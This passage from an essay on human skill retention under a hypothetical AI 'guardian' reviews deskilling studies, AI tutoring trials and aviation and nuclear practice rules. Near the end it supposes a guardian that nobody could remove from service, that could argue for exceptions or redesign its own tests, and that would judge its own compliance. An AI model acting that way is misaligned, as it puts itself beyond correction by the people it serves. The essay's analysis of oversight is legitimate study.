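Hand skills can fade too, however. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, using only the basic instruments. Fine control of the aircraft depended more on how much the pilots had flown recently than on their total experience. The study compared different pilots at one time instead of following the same pilots for years, and long-haul pilots, who make few landings, differ from short-haul pilots in other ways too. Still, it suggests that pilots keep their hand skills partly by using them.

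That is probably one reason why hand skills lasted better in the first study. Airline pilots usually take off by hand and often land by hand, so they practice steering regularly even in a highly automated aircraft. But they don't have to work out the aircraft's position when a screen displays it all day. Steering also gives pilots continuous cues about what to do next. If the nose drifts to the left, they see it and push back. Diagnosing a failed instrument offers no such cues, so the pilot has to suspect that something is wrong, remember what to check, and keep the whole situation in mind while checking.

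A pilot can watch an autopilot without practising this kind of thinking. The Norwegian and Polish endoscopists were in a similar position, because the AI had taken over some of the looking while they still steered the camera themselves. Failures to reach the far end of the bowel stayed rare in Poland, at 4 patients before and 8 after.

In the waterworks, this would make fault-finding skills easier to lose than pump skills. A crew that turned valves every week on the guardian's instructions might stay good at it for years and still not know which valve to turn when the chlorine fell.

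### How fast unused skills fade

The usual starting point on how fast people lose skills is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis that combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. People lost almost no skill within a day of training. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread).

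If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size puts the average person at a level that about 92% of the group had exceeded when training ended. The measure compares people with the group and has no zero point, so it can't be used to calculate what share of their skill they lost.

Losses were smaller for physical tasks than for mental ones, which agrees with what the pilots showed. They were also smaller for tasks that depend on speed than for those that depend on accuracy, and smaller for realistic tasks than for ones made up for an experiment. By that pattern, the ability to calculate a chlorine dose or trace a fault should fade faster than the ability to start a pump.

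The review lists overlearning and the similarity between training and later working conditions among the factors that affect retention. Overlearning means continuing to practise a task after one can do it correctly. A crew that kept drilling well after its first success, on the real plant and without help from the guardian, should therefore retain more skill than one that stopped after passing a simulator test.

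Much of this research concerns people who had only recently learned the task, so the figure for a year shouldn't be applied directly to people like the Polish endoscopists. Twenty-seven years of colonoscopies is far more overlearning than any training experiment could produce. An expert who stopped completely would probably lose skill more slowly than a recent trainee and relearn it faster. We can't tell from these studies how much slower the loss would be over ten or twenty years of disuse, so mathematical models of skill loss have to assume a rate.

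### From three months to two centuries

The evidence that experts lose skills when they use AI for part of their work is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, and treated it as an early signal. Two other studies found no decline but could have missed a modest one. Experiments on learners have found clearer harm, but Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, consider it unclear whether that harm extends to skills people have already built.

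Evidence from everyday life is mixed too. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Neither finding proves causation. The second also concerns general cognitive health, and people can stay mentally sharp into old age while losing a specific skill such as map reading.

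The case that complete disuse erodes skill is much stronger, and an unrestricted guardian would bring complete disuse. None of the clinical studies tested anything close to that. The AI did one part of one procedure, the doctors did the rest, and most of the experts in Poland went back to working alone every few days. The absence of a clear loss under those conditions is not a sign that people could hand over the whole job for a decade and then take it back.

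Projecting the Polish result forwards would be just as mistaken, because a single before-and-after comparison can't show whether the drop was steady or would continue. At six percentage points every three months, the detection rate would reach zero in about fourteen months, which nobody expects. If the drop came from inattention, it might have happened in the first few weeks and then stopped.

Even a perfect study of experts would provide little evidence about people born after the guardian took over. The doctors in the Polish study, for example, had all learned to find adenomas themselves before an AI could do it for them.

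## Can AI teach skills that last without it?

People born after the guardian took over would have to learn from it, or from someone it had taught. The duty to train therefore works only if people keep what an AI has taught them once the AI is gone. Researchers have tested this by having one group practise a task with an AI and another practise without it, then testing both groups without the AI. The AI group usually does better during practice. On the test, it has done anywhere from clearly worse to much better than the other group, depending largely on what the AI did for people during practice.

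### Practising with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the larger experiments, held at a secondary school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils practised maths problems in class. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group had GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints instead of full solutions. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. There were four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and the pupils then had to work without any AI.

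The study's preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that practice scores rose 48% with GPT Base and 127% with GPT Tutor. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had the AI. Bastani and colleagues think the GPT Base pupils had used it as a "crutch". GPT Tutor's hints largely prevented this loss. But despite their gains in practice, the GPT Tutor pupils did only about as well in the exam as pupils who had worked from a textbook, so there is little sign that they learned more with the AI.

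The harm can appear within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults, each lasting about 15 minutes. Roughly half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they practised. In the experiments on fractions, the model already had the solution to every problem, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone or skip.

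| Task (people analysed) | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the top row is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but not from the group with it, because GPT-5 could get them past the cut-off. When the researchers repeated the experiment and excluded people based on a short test beforehand, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

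People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so some of the drop must have another cause. In each experiment, the extra skipping was about half as large as the drop in problems solved, so giving up could explain up to half of it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to answers in seconds find the same work harder when they have to do it alone. People who never work unaided also don't find out what they are capable of. Giving up in this way looks like the loss of initiative included in the definition of enfeeblement. But participants received the same pay whatever they answered, so they lost no money by skipping. A crew whose town was running out of water would have a much better reason to keep trying. The researchers also tested people immediately, so the effect might have worn off by the next morning.

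Experienced workers can miss out on learning too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. On a 27-point quiz taken without AI, that half scored 4.15 points lower than the others, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. That is about 15% of the marks, although the paper and Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, both report 17%. The programmers with AI also weren't significantly faster.

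The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. Airline pilots kept their manual flying skills better than their ability to diagnose a failed instrument. So fault-finding may be the hardest skill to learn from a helpful AI and one of the easiest to lose. It is also the skill a waterworks crew would need most if the guardian failed.

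### Trials in which AI taught well

The largest benefit appeared in a Harvard trial by Kestin and colleagues, which compared an AI tutor designed for teaching with an active class led by an experienced instructor. According to the website Live in the Future, the trial had 194 students, and those with the AI tutor scored 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations higher and needed 49 minutes instead of 60. The advantage held when they took a test without the AI. Even the lower figure would put the average student with the AI tutor above about 77% of those in the class. A good class is also a more demanding comparison than a textbook. But Harvard students are unusually good at learning, and they spent less than an hour with the tutor, while a trade takes years to learn.

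Two older studies are also encouraging. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho gave 274 people maths problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors could easily have been chance. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners at after-school coding clubs and camps in Canada used a model that wrote code for them. They worked faster and with less frustration, and did no worse later without it. They also had to modify code by hand, which may be why they did better than Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

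Evidence from workplaces is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Song Yao, 2026) describes a call centre where staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it, though some of that improvement may have come from ordinary experience. It also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, after which only the senior lawyers did better than a control group when working without AI. The juniors showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly, possibly because some learned from the assistant while others relied on it to do the work.

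Research on older tools is somewhat reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. But they add that AI might be different, because a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while generative AI can take over that decision too.

A two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee middle schools comes closer to what the duty to train would involve. In Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026), randomly chosen pupils in daily remedial maths sessions used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached them and was set not to give answers. Their maths achievement rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about a tenth of the smallest gain reported from Harvard. A full year of active participation would have raised it by about 0.14.

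These gains are useful for pupils who have fallen behind, but Oreopoulos and Low note that they resemble the gains from Khan Academy practice without AI. Khanmigo may have added almost nothing. Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, reports that pupils used it on only about a third of the days they worked on the site, and that many sent it off-topic messages or tried to make it give them the answers. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, whose organisation did not design or run the study, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" the higher figure, 0.14. That is a fair measure of what the lessons can do for pupils who take part, but a mandate would also have to work for those who don't.

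A guardian would presumably be a far better tutor than Khanmigo, but that might help less than expected. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the results of newer and older ChatGPT models, which suggests that the teaching rarely needed anything the older ones couldn't do. The step from those models to a guardian would be much larger than the step between them. Still, the pupils in Tennessee had somebody who could explain fractions but no reason to listen.

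### How much of the thinking the learner does

Most of these results make sense if people learn by thinking for themselves, and an AI helps or harms their learning by changing how much of that thinking they do. Richardson and colleagues argue that people acquire a skill by attempting, failing and revising, and that nobody learns to paint by looking at finished paintings. A pupil who copies a solution from GPT Base likewise sees a finished answer without attempting or revising one.

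Song Yao expresses the idea in a small model. A learner's unassisted skill is *z* = *L*(*e*, *a*), where *e* is the effort she puts into practice and *a* is how much she uses AI. Yao sets *L*(0, *a*) = 0, so a learner who makes no effort gains no skill, however good her AI-assisted work looks. Yao also assumes that AI makes effort more productive, so a learner who works hard learns more if she uses AI more.

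The experiments support the first assumption better than the second. In the larger fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they had mostly asked GPT-5 for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had the AI. As with GPT Tutor, hints prevented the loss but didn't raise scores above those of people who had worked without AI. The Harvard trial is better evidence that AI can make effort more productive.

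Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort most of the programmers who had AI into six groups by how they used it.

| What the programmer did | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept having the AI check and fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
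| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The programmers without AI averaged about two-thirds, so the twelve people in the bottom three rows learned roughly as much as if they had worked alone. Time on the task was a poor guide to learning, since the programmers who kept sending their errors back to the AI took the longest and scored lowest. But these groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

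In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured independent thinking more directly, using logic puzzles in which 124 adults put six objects in order from five clues. Everyone solved puzzles alone at first. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object for a small score penalty, which was higher for one group than the other. Everyone then worked alone again. By the end, people without AI had improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, the higher-penalty group by 1.66 and the lower-penalty group by 1.32. The difference between the no-AI and lower-penalty groups was not significant by the usual standard. In the final round, the lower-penalty group was no less accurate than the others but took 112 seconds a puzzle, against 92 for those without AI.

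The researchers also recorded what share of the time each person spent thinking before asking for help. People who thought alone for longer improved more, but the number of times they asked for help made no difference once the researchers allowed for initial ability. An extra minute of solo thinking in the 20 minutes went with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. If this holds more widely, an inspector would learn more from how long the waterworks crew looks for a fault before calling the guardian than from how often the crew calls.

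These comparisons are all weakened by the fact that people chose how to use the AI. Keen people may both think harder and learn more, whatever tool they have. One result from Liu and colleagues shows how much this could matter. The 37 people who had access to GPT-5 but said they hadn't used it went on to solve 89% of the problems, against 77% for the group without access. Neither group had used the AI, so it can't have caused the difference. Chance may account for some of it, but people who turn down easy answers are probably also better at persevering.

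The Turkish experiment is therefore the best evidence that effort causes the learning, because the researchers, not the pupils, decided who got hints and who got answers. A newer comparison in *AI Cosmos* (2026) is consistent with this. Learners gained 0.56 standard deviations more from a tutoring system built around practical exercises than from a plain AI assistant, though the confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 1.05. The tutoring system's advantage over an AI playing the part of a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance.

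### Help that leaves the work to the learner

If the explanation is right, the guardian should hold back whichever part of the work it is trying to teach. Wu and colleagues suggest requiring a first attempt before any help, delaying the help, giving only part of a hint, or asking the learner to reflect. Their experiment tested none of these, but it did vary how much people were charged for help. Those charged 0.18 points per request asked half as often as those charged 0.1, though this difference was also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

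GPT Tutor gives partial hints the strongest support. The content of the hint probably matters too. Wu and colleagues cite chess research in which the effect of AI help depended on whether it told players what move to make or only drew their attention to something. When the chlorine level falls, the guardian could tell the crew to look at the dosing pumps without naming the faulty valve. The crew would still have to work out what was wrong, but wouldn't waste time searching the rest of the plant.

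Delays are harder to get right. Khan Academy found that pupils stay more engaged when replies come faster, and has worked to speed up Khanmigo. A guardian could reply at once with a question and delay only the answer, so the crew knows it has received their message.

Learners will also look for ways around the restrictions. In two early pilots by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did when the instructions were stricter. Liu and colleagues expect tutors that ask questions instead of answering them to be only "band-aids" while AI offers everyone such an easy way to avoid effort. A guardian might be able to prevent this if it also controlled the other AI systems, because a pupil who couldn't get the answer from the guardian would then have no other AI to ask.

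But withholding answers doesn't make people work. Many of the pupils in Tennessee stopped using the tutor. The duty to hold back help can stop people from taking a short cut, but they still need a reason to learn, which the duty to reserve tasks might provide. If the crew's repair determines how soon the pressure returns, its members have a stronger reason to learn about pumps than most pupils have to learn fractions.

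### Contests without AI

Another approach is to let people practise with AI however they like and test them regularly without it. Competitive programming has worked roughly this way since AI tools arrived. Anyone can practise on Codeforces, a website with programming problems and rated contests, and nothing stops them from using AI. Contestants at two major competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics, must get through qualifying rounds and then solve problems under supervision without AI.

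Song Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and identified those who had reached the finals of either competition. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for practice habits consistent with AI use: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. Non-finalists who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved less. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among finalists.

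At the ICPC, contestants who had taken up competitive programming since mid-2021 did slightly better if their practice had shifted further towards the pattern. Among them, a shift of one standard deviation went with about 0.16 more problems solved than the same shift did among contestants who had started before 2019. The newer contestants' teams solved 4.8 problems on average. Yao argues that the qualifying rounds keep out people who let AI do their practice for them, and that those who remain mostly use it to practise harder and benefit from it.

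The evidence for this is fragile. The ICPC result is based on 67 newer contestants. The change in practice habits didn't coincide with the release of ChatGPT, and it was larger on hard problems than on the easiest ones, where AI would have been most useful. The difference between finalists and everyone else depends partly on which users stayed active on the site, and could be close to zero. Coaching is another possible explanation, since many finalists train in university programmes.

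Even if Yao is right, the qualifying rounds may only select people who would practise properly whatever the rules are, without making anyone more skilled. Alternatively, people may practise properly because they know they will face a test without AI. Yao's data fit both explanations. He thinks the prospect of a test might matter more for something like a medical licence, which people take individually and can retake, than for a tournament. A licence for water operators would be that kind of test.

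Selection would help maintain a skill reserve even if the test taught nothing. The town needs about thirty people who can run the plant alone, and a test without the guardian would identify them, provided enough residents had already learned the skill. After a few generations of never-skilling, nobody might pass even a fair test. A test that only selects would also do nothing for the other residents, who, according to the intrinsic argument, need something real to do too.

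### Years, whole populations and practical skills

Most of these experiments involved no more than a few hours of teaching, and several tested people straight afterwards. The Tennessee trial lasted two years, but its pupils rarely used the AI. None of the experiments trained people with AI, left them without practice for a year and then tested them. Anyone planning a skill reserve would need to know how well people do after such a gap, because the guardian could fail long after their training ends.

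No one knows how AI is affecting the skills of whole populations, either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled experiments can measure whether people are acquiring a skill, but only in fairly small groups. Records of AI use cover far more people, but they show what people do with the skills they have, not whether they are forming new ones. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem on a small scale, where people's performance with the AI led to overestimates of how well they would do without it. A guardian that watched everyone work with its help could make the same mistake about a whole town. To avoid this, it would have to stop helping a random sample of people now and then and see how they managed.

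All the experiments described here taught mental skills, mostly maths and programming, and tested them in calm conditions. A waterworks crew may have to find a fault at night, with alarms going and 20,000 people waiting for water. It also has to do physical work. An AI can explain how to free a seized valve, but a learner needs a real valve to find out how hard she can turn it before it breaks.

The participants had presumably also learned to read, count and concentrate from human parents and teachers before they used an AI tutor. Children under a guardian might learn even these skills from a machine, and no experiment has tested anything close to that. The crew would also need to know how to teach. If the guardian trained every operator, the town might have thirty good operators when the guardian failed, but nobody who had ever trained one.

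## What have existing rules on manual practice achieved?

Airlines and nuclear power stations already work under small versions of a self-sufficiency mandate. Machines do much of the work, and regulators want people to stay able to take over. Some of the regulators' documents only give advice, but others bar people from the job until they have practised. The binding rules guarantee a little practice. Nobody knows how much effect the advice has had, and there is little evidence that either has made people more skilled.

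### Advice to fly by hand

In January 2013 the US airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, because an analysis of flight records had found more manual handling errors. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low, since continuous use of the autopilot does not reinforce manual skill.

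A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), went further by encouraging pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly entire flights. Captains would decide case by case, based on factors such as weather and traffic. The FAA also told airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they had scientific evidence for the number. It repeated that warning in *Flightpath Management* (2022), a longer guide that is not legally binding.

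The FAA has asked airlines for more manual practice without saying how much. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) gives a figure, 20% of tasks without AI, but it comes from a simulation and not from a working rule. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also only given advice. Its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) states that the recommendations are not mandatory.

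*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, examined what the first American alert had achieved. The auditors visited nine airlines picked at random from 81. They found that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand any more than before. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots use automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

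Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which sounds like the FAA's advice, but its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in them.

The FAA was also reducing pilots' opportunities to fly by hand. By the time of the audit, it had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automation. Airlines also require the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where aircraft may be separated vertically by only 1,000 feet. These changes have real benefits, but they mean that more of each flight needs the autopilot's precision. A waterworks crew would also have fewer chances to practice manual control if the town rebuilt its pipes to depend on the guardian's exact control of pressure.

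The FAA agreed with the auditors that it needed standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice, and said training rules it issued in 2013 already dealt with this. The auditors weren't satisfied, because the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the new training would be enough.

The FAA's notice *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2020) proposed asking airlines what they had done about the second alert. The questionnaire, *SAFO Survey for Training*, rightly asks what data airlines used to judge whether their changes had worked. But answering is voluntary, and staff report on their own airline, so the answers can mislead. In a 2010 study that the auditors cite, 80% of 30 airline pilots said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet the group's average scores for manual flying fell below the FAA's standard.

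A more recent survey suggests that the advice has had limited effect. The trade publisher Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes answers from 22 or 23 airlines (it gives both numbers). Of these, 30% admitted they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. Some respondents complained that many airlines still discourage or forbid manual flying on ordinary flights. Others wrote that pilots avoid it because the airline's monitoring software might flag them for exceeding its limits.

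The survey is too small to establish a "crisis", but the FAA's 2022 guide also reports that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually takeoff and landing. Since nobody measured manual flying across the industry before 2013, the advice may have slowed a decline or had no effect.

The pilots' fear of monitoring complicates the auditors' call for more measurement. An inspector needs to know how often people practise, but if the same records expose every small error, people will practise less. A town could partly avoid this by counting the shifts its crew runs by hand without reporting each slightly wrong chlorine dose to the council.

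### Rules that can stop people from working

The binding rules are much more specific. The rules for American pilots are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Its *Pilot qualification* and *Pilots* rules apply to airlines, while its *Pilot qualifications* and *Pilot in command* rules apply to charter flights. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises the rules for operators of nuclear reactors.

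| Who | What they must do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly, or in a simulator | Every 90 days |
| Airline pilots | Simulator exercises, including very slow flight and loss of airspeed readings by hand, and recovery from stalls | Every 24 months |
| Charter captains with passengers | Three takeoffs and three landings as the only person at the controls | Every 90 days |
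| Charter captains | A flight check by the FAA or a check pilot it has approved | Every 12 months |
| Reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the job | Every quarter |
| Reactor operators | An operating test, and practice in handling specified abnormal events | Every year |

People who miss the required practice must practise under supervision before returning to normal duty. An airline pilot who misses the three required landings has to make three more under a check pilot, with a simulated engine failure on one of the takeoffs. The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient or requires further manoeuvres. A reactor operator who misses the required shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision.

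This way of returning to practice has been used on a large scale at least once. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* explains that relief pilots on international routes have always had to renew their landings in a simulator, and that many domestic pilots had to do so during the pandemic. The rule identified pilots who were out of practice and gave them a way to return. A town's residents would want the same after a long period in which the guardian did everything.

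The rules require little practice, though. An airline pilot needs only about a dozen landings a year, and the airline rule, unlike the one for charter captains, doesn't state that the pilot must be the one at the controls. Pilots find recognising a failed instrument harder than steering, but the rule requires the closest exercise to it, the loss of airspeed readings, only once every two years.

The reactor rule requires 56 or 60 hours a quarter, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. But those hours don't have to be worked without automation, so operators at a waterworks that ran itself could meet the rule by sitting in the control room and watching. A crew that ran the plant by hand one week in four would get about 130 hours of practice a quarter.

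It is hard to tell whether any of these rules keeps people more skilled than they would otherwise be, because the rules apply to everyone in the job and leave no similar group for comparison. Gan and Gan conclude that none of the evidence from aviation, nuclear power or medicine isolates the effect of a change in practice on what people can later do unaided. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that pilots who had flown recently tended to have better manual control, which supports having some time limit but doesn't show that 90 days is better than 30 or 180.

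The FAA's 2022 guide warns that pilots know many of the hand-flown test exercises so well that the results may not reflect their skill at other tasks. It recommends adding unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. Pilots may also keep the automation on where the test allows it. One pilot who examines others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake during the test. Testers of the waterworks crew would therefore have to disconnect the guardian, not just ask the crew to manage without it.

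### Unaided cases before AI access

The rules for pilots and reactor operators mainly protect skills that people already have. Preventing never-skilling, where people never acquire the skill, requires a different kind of rule, such as making beginners do a certain number of cases alone before they may use AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists this among the methods that institutions use to keep people involved. The others are AI-free settings, access in stages, and requiring people to commit to a judgement before consulting the AI. At the oil company Shell, employees early in their careers must frame a problem themselves before using AI.

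Singh and colleagues describe these as institutional choices, not licence conditions. An employer can drop such a policy whenever it becomes inconvenient, and in their economic model it has a reason to. Keeping a worker involved lowers output now if the AI is better at the job, and the worker may take the resulting skill to another firm. But the model also allows for the opposite result, in which firms compete for good workers by offering jobs that build skill.

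The European Union's AI Act is closer to a binding rule. According to Gan and Gan, it requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Unlike aviation rules that require pilots to have made recent landings, it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could cope if part of the system became unavailable.

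A minimum number of unaided cases would also not be enough on its own to maintain a skill. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study had all far exceeded any likely minimum. If the AI caused the fall in their detection rate, even very experienced doctors would need regular unaided practice.

### Why landings are easier to enforce than advice

In its first alert, the FAA asked airlines to provide "appropriate opportunities" for manual flying. An airline could believe it was doing so while its pilots hardly ever flew manually, and an inspector would have had trouble proving otherwise. The rule requiring three landings in 90 days leaves much less room for dispute because it specifies the task and the period. A pilot who hasn't done the landings can't fly, so the airline also has a reason to arrange the practice, since it would otherwise lose the use of a pilot it is paying.

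Rules can require pilots to practise in a simulator what would be reckless on a real flight, such as recovering from a full stall. But simulators are easier than real flights. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the survey that Halldale describes, points out that real flights involve fatigue, busier traffic and surprise. Most of the airlines in the survey favoured practice on ordinary flights, but they disagreed about making any of it mandatory. This is a reason for the waterworks to keep the week on the real plant, even if the guardian could build a superb simulator.

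Examiners matter because people judge their own skill poorly and their employers have an interest in passing them. The American rules rely on check pilots, who can refuse to certify someone after watching them fly. These checks only work if the examiners keep up their own skills.

### Where the comparison with a guardian breaks down

Pilots and reactor operators belong to small, paid professions, and most of them presumably want to keep their jobs, so barring them from work is a serious penalty. A resident who had never wanted to work nights at the waterworks might be glad to fail the test. The town would have to pay its crew well, or make the work respected, before losing it became a penalty.

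Regulators can also be strict with pilots, since an airline that runs short of qualified ones can cancel flights. A town can't go without water, so if half the crew failed their test in the week the guardian broke down, the town would have to use them anyway. A test would therefore have to come early enough for the crew to retrain.

Aviation regulators know roughly what to make people practise because aircraft have failed before. The FAA based its 2022 guide on extensive study of accidents and incidents, and its first alert also began with records of what had gone wrong. If a guardian had worked perfectly for eighty years, there would be no such records. People could ask the guardian how it was likely to fail, but its answer would be least reliable if the fault lay in its understanding of itself.

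Both professions also depend on people who are still in practice. A lapsed pilot goes to a check pilot, and a lapsed reactor operator works under supervision. If everybody in the town had lapsed, only the guardian could supervise them, and it would be judging whether it had met its own obligations.

The biggest difference is that people have more power over an autopilot than they would have over a guardian AI. The FAA can forbid pilots to use the autopilot below a certain height, and it requires a control that disengages the autopilot quickly. The autopilot can't argue for an exception or redesign the test. The rules bind airlines and pilots, whom the government can punish, whereas the mandate would bind the guardian itself. Nobody could take the guardian out of service for neglecting the crew's training, so the town would have to rely on the guardian wanting to provide it.

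## Which skills, how much practice and how many people?

Anyone writing a self-sufficiency mandate would have to specify the skills, the amount of practice and the number of people without the accident records that aviation regulators have. Ordinary reasoning is a fair guide to the skills. Researchers have built mathematical models to estimate the other two, but the models produce precise figures from weak evidence.

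### Choosing the skills

A town can't keep people in practice at everything a guardian does. It could choose which skills to maintain based on how soon people would need them after the guardian failed, how long they would take to relearn, whether anyone could learn them from text, and whether learning other skills depends on them.

The town needs people already in practice at a skill if it would need that skill before anyone could relearn it. If relearning takes three months and the town's stores last a year, a manual and a few people able to teach would be enough. Stores can therefore replace practice in some skills. A year's supply of grain gives new farmers a year to learn, but emergency surgery can't be stored, so the town needs surgeons who are already in practice.

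Manuals matter because they are much easier to keep than skilled people, but they work badly for skills that depend on touch and judgement. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes how people in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows. The work took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. The techniques for straightening the wood and attaching the feathers were hard to work out alone, and small errors badly affected how the arrow flew.

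Losing one skill can also prevent people from learning others. Park and colleagues give the examples of calculus, which requires algebra, and advanced surgery, which requires basic surgery.

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Skill | When people would need it | Time to relearn | Can people learn it from text? | Do other skills depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment | Within days | Months for routine work, longer for fault-finding | Doses and tests, yes; fault-finding, poorly | A few |
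| Surgery | Within hours, for a few patients | About ten years | Hardly at all | Some medical skills |
| Crop growing | Within months, or at the next sowing | Several seasons | Partly, but not the local soil and pests | Seed saving, keeping animals |
| Software repair | At once, if the pumps need software | Years | Better than the others | Much technical work |

The case for keeping a standing reserve of trained people is strongest for water treatment, because the town would run out of clean water long before anyone could learn to trace a fault in the plant.

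Surgery takes the longest to relearn, but few residents would need an operation in any one week, so a small group of surgeons with a lot of practice would do more good than a large group with a little. Keeping them in practice would achieve little if nobody could make or store the anaesthetics, sterile instruments and antibiotics they need.

With most crops, a grower gets one attempt a year, and a mistake can ruin the whole harvest. But stored food gives the town time, so it could probably manage with a modest number of growers who know the local soil and can teach their neighbours.

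Software is the easiest of the four to learn from text, because code is text and people can often see at once whether a repair has worked. But they might not understand software the guardian wrote. The town could do better by fitting its pumps with hand controls, so that it has water while somebody works on the software.

Reading, arithmetic and teaching help people learn other skills more than anything in the table does. A town without them couldn't use its manuals or train replacements for its crew, though they don't look like emergency skills. Whether some other useful skills are too dangerous to spread widely is a separate question.

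### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues offer the most explicit model of how much practice people need. Their "enrichment paradox" is that a better AI can leave people less capable, because they hand over more work and practise less. The name comes from ecology, where giving a prey species more food can destabilise the populations of both the prey and its predators.

In the model, *H* is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full skill, and *D* is the share of tasks that people hand to the AI. Skill changes over time according to this equation:

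d*H*/d*t* = *a*(*H* + *e*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*

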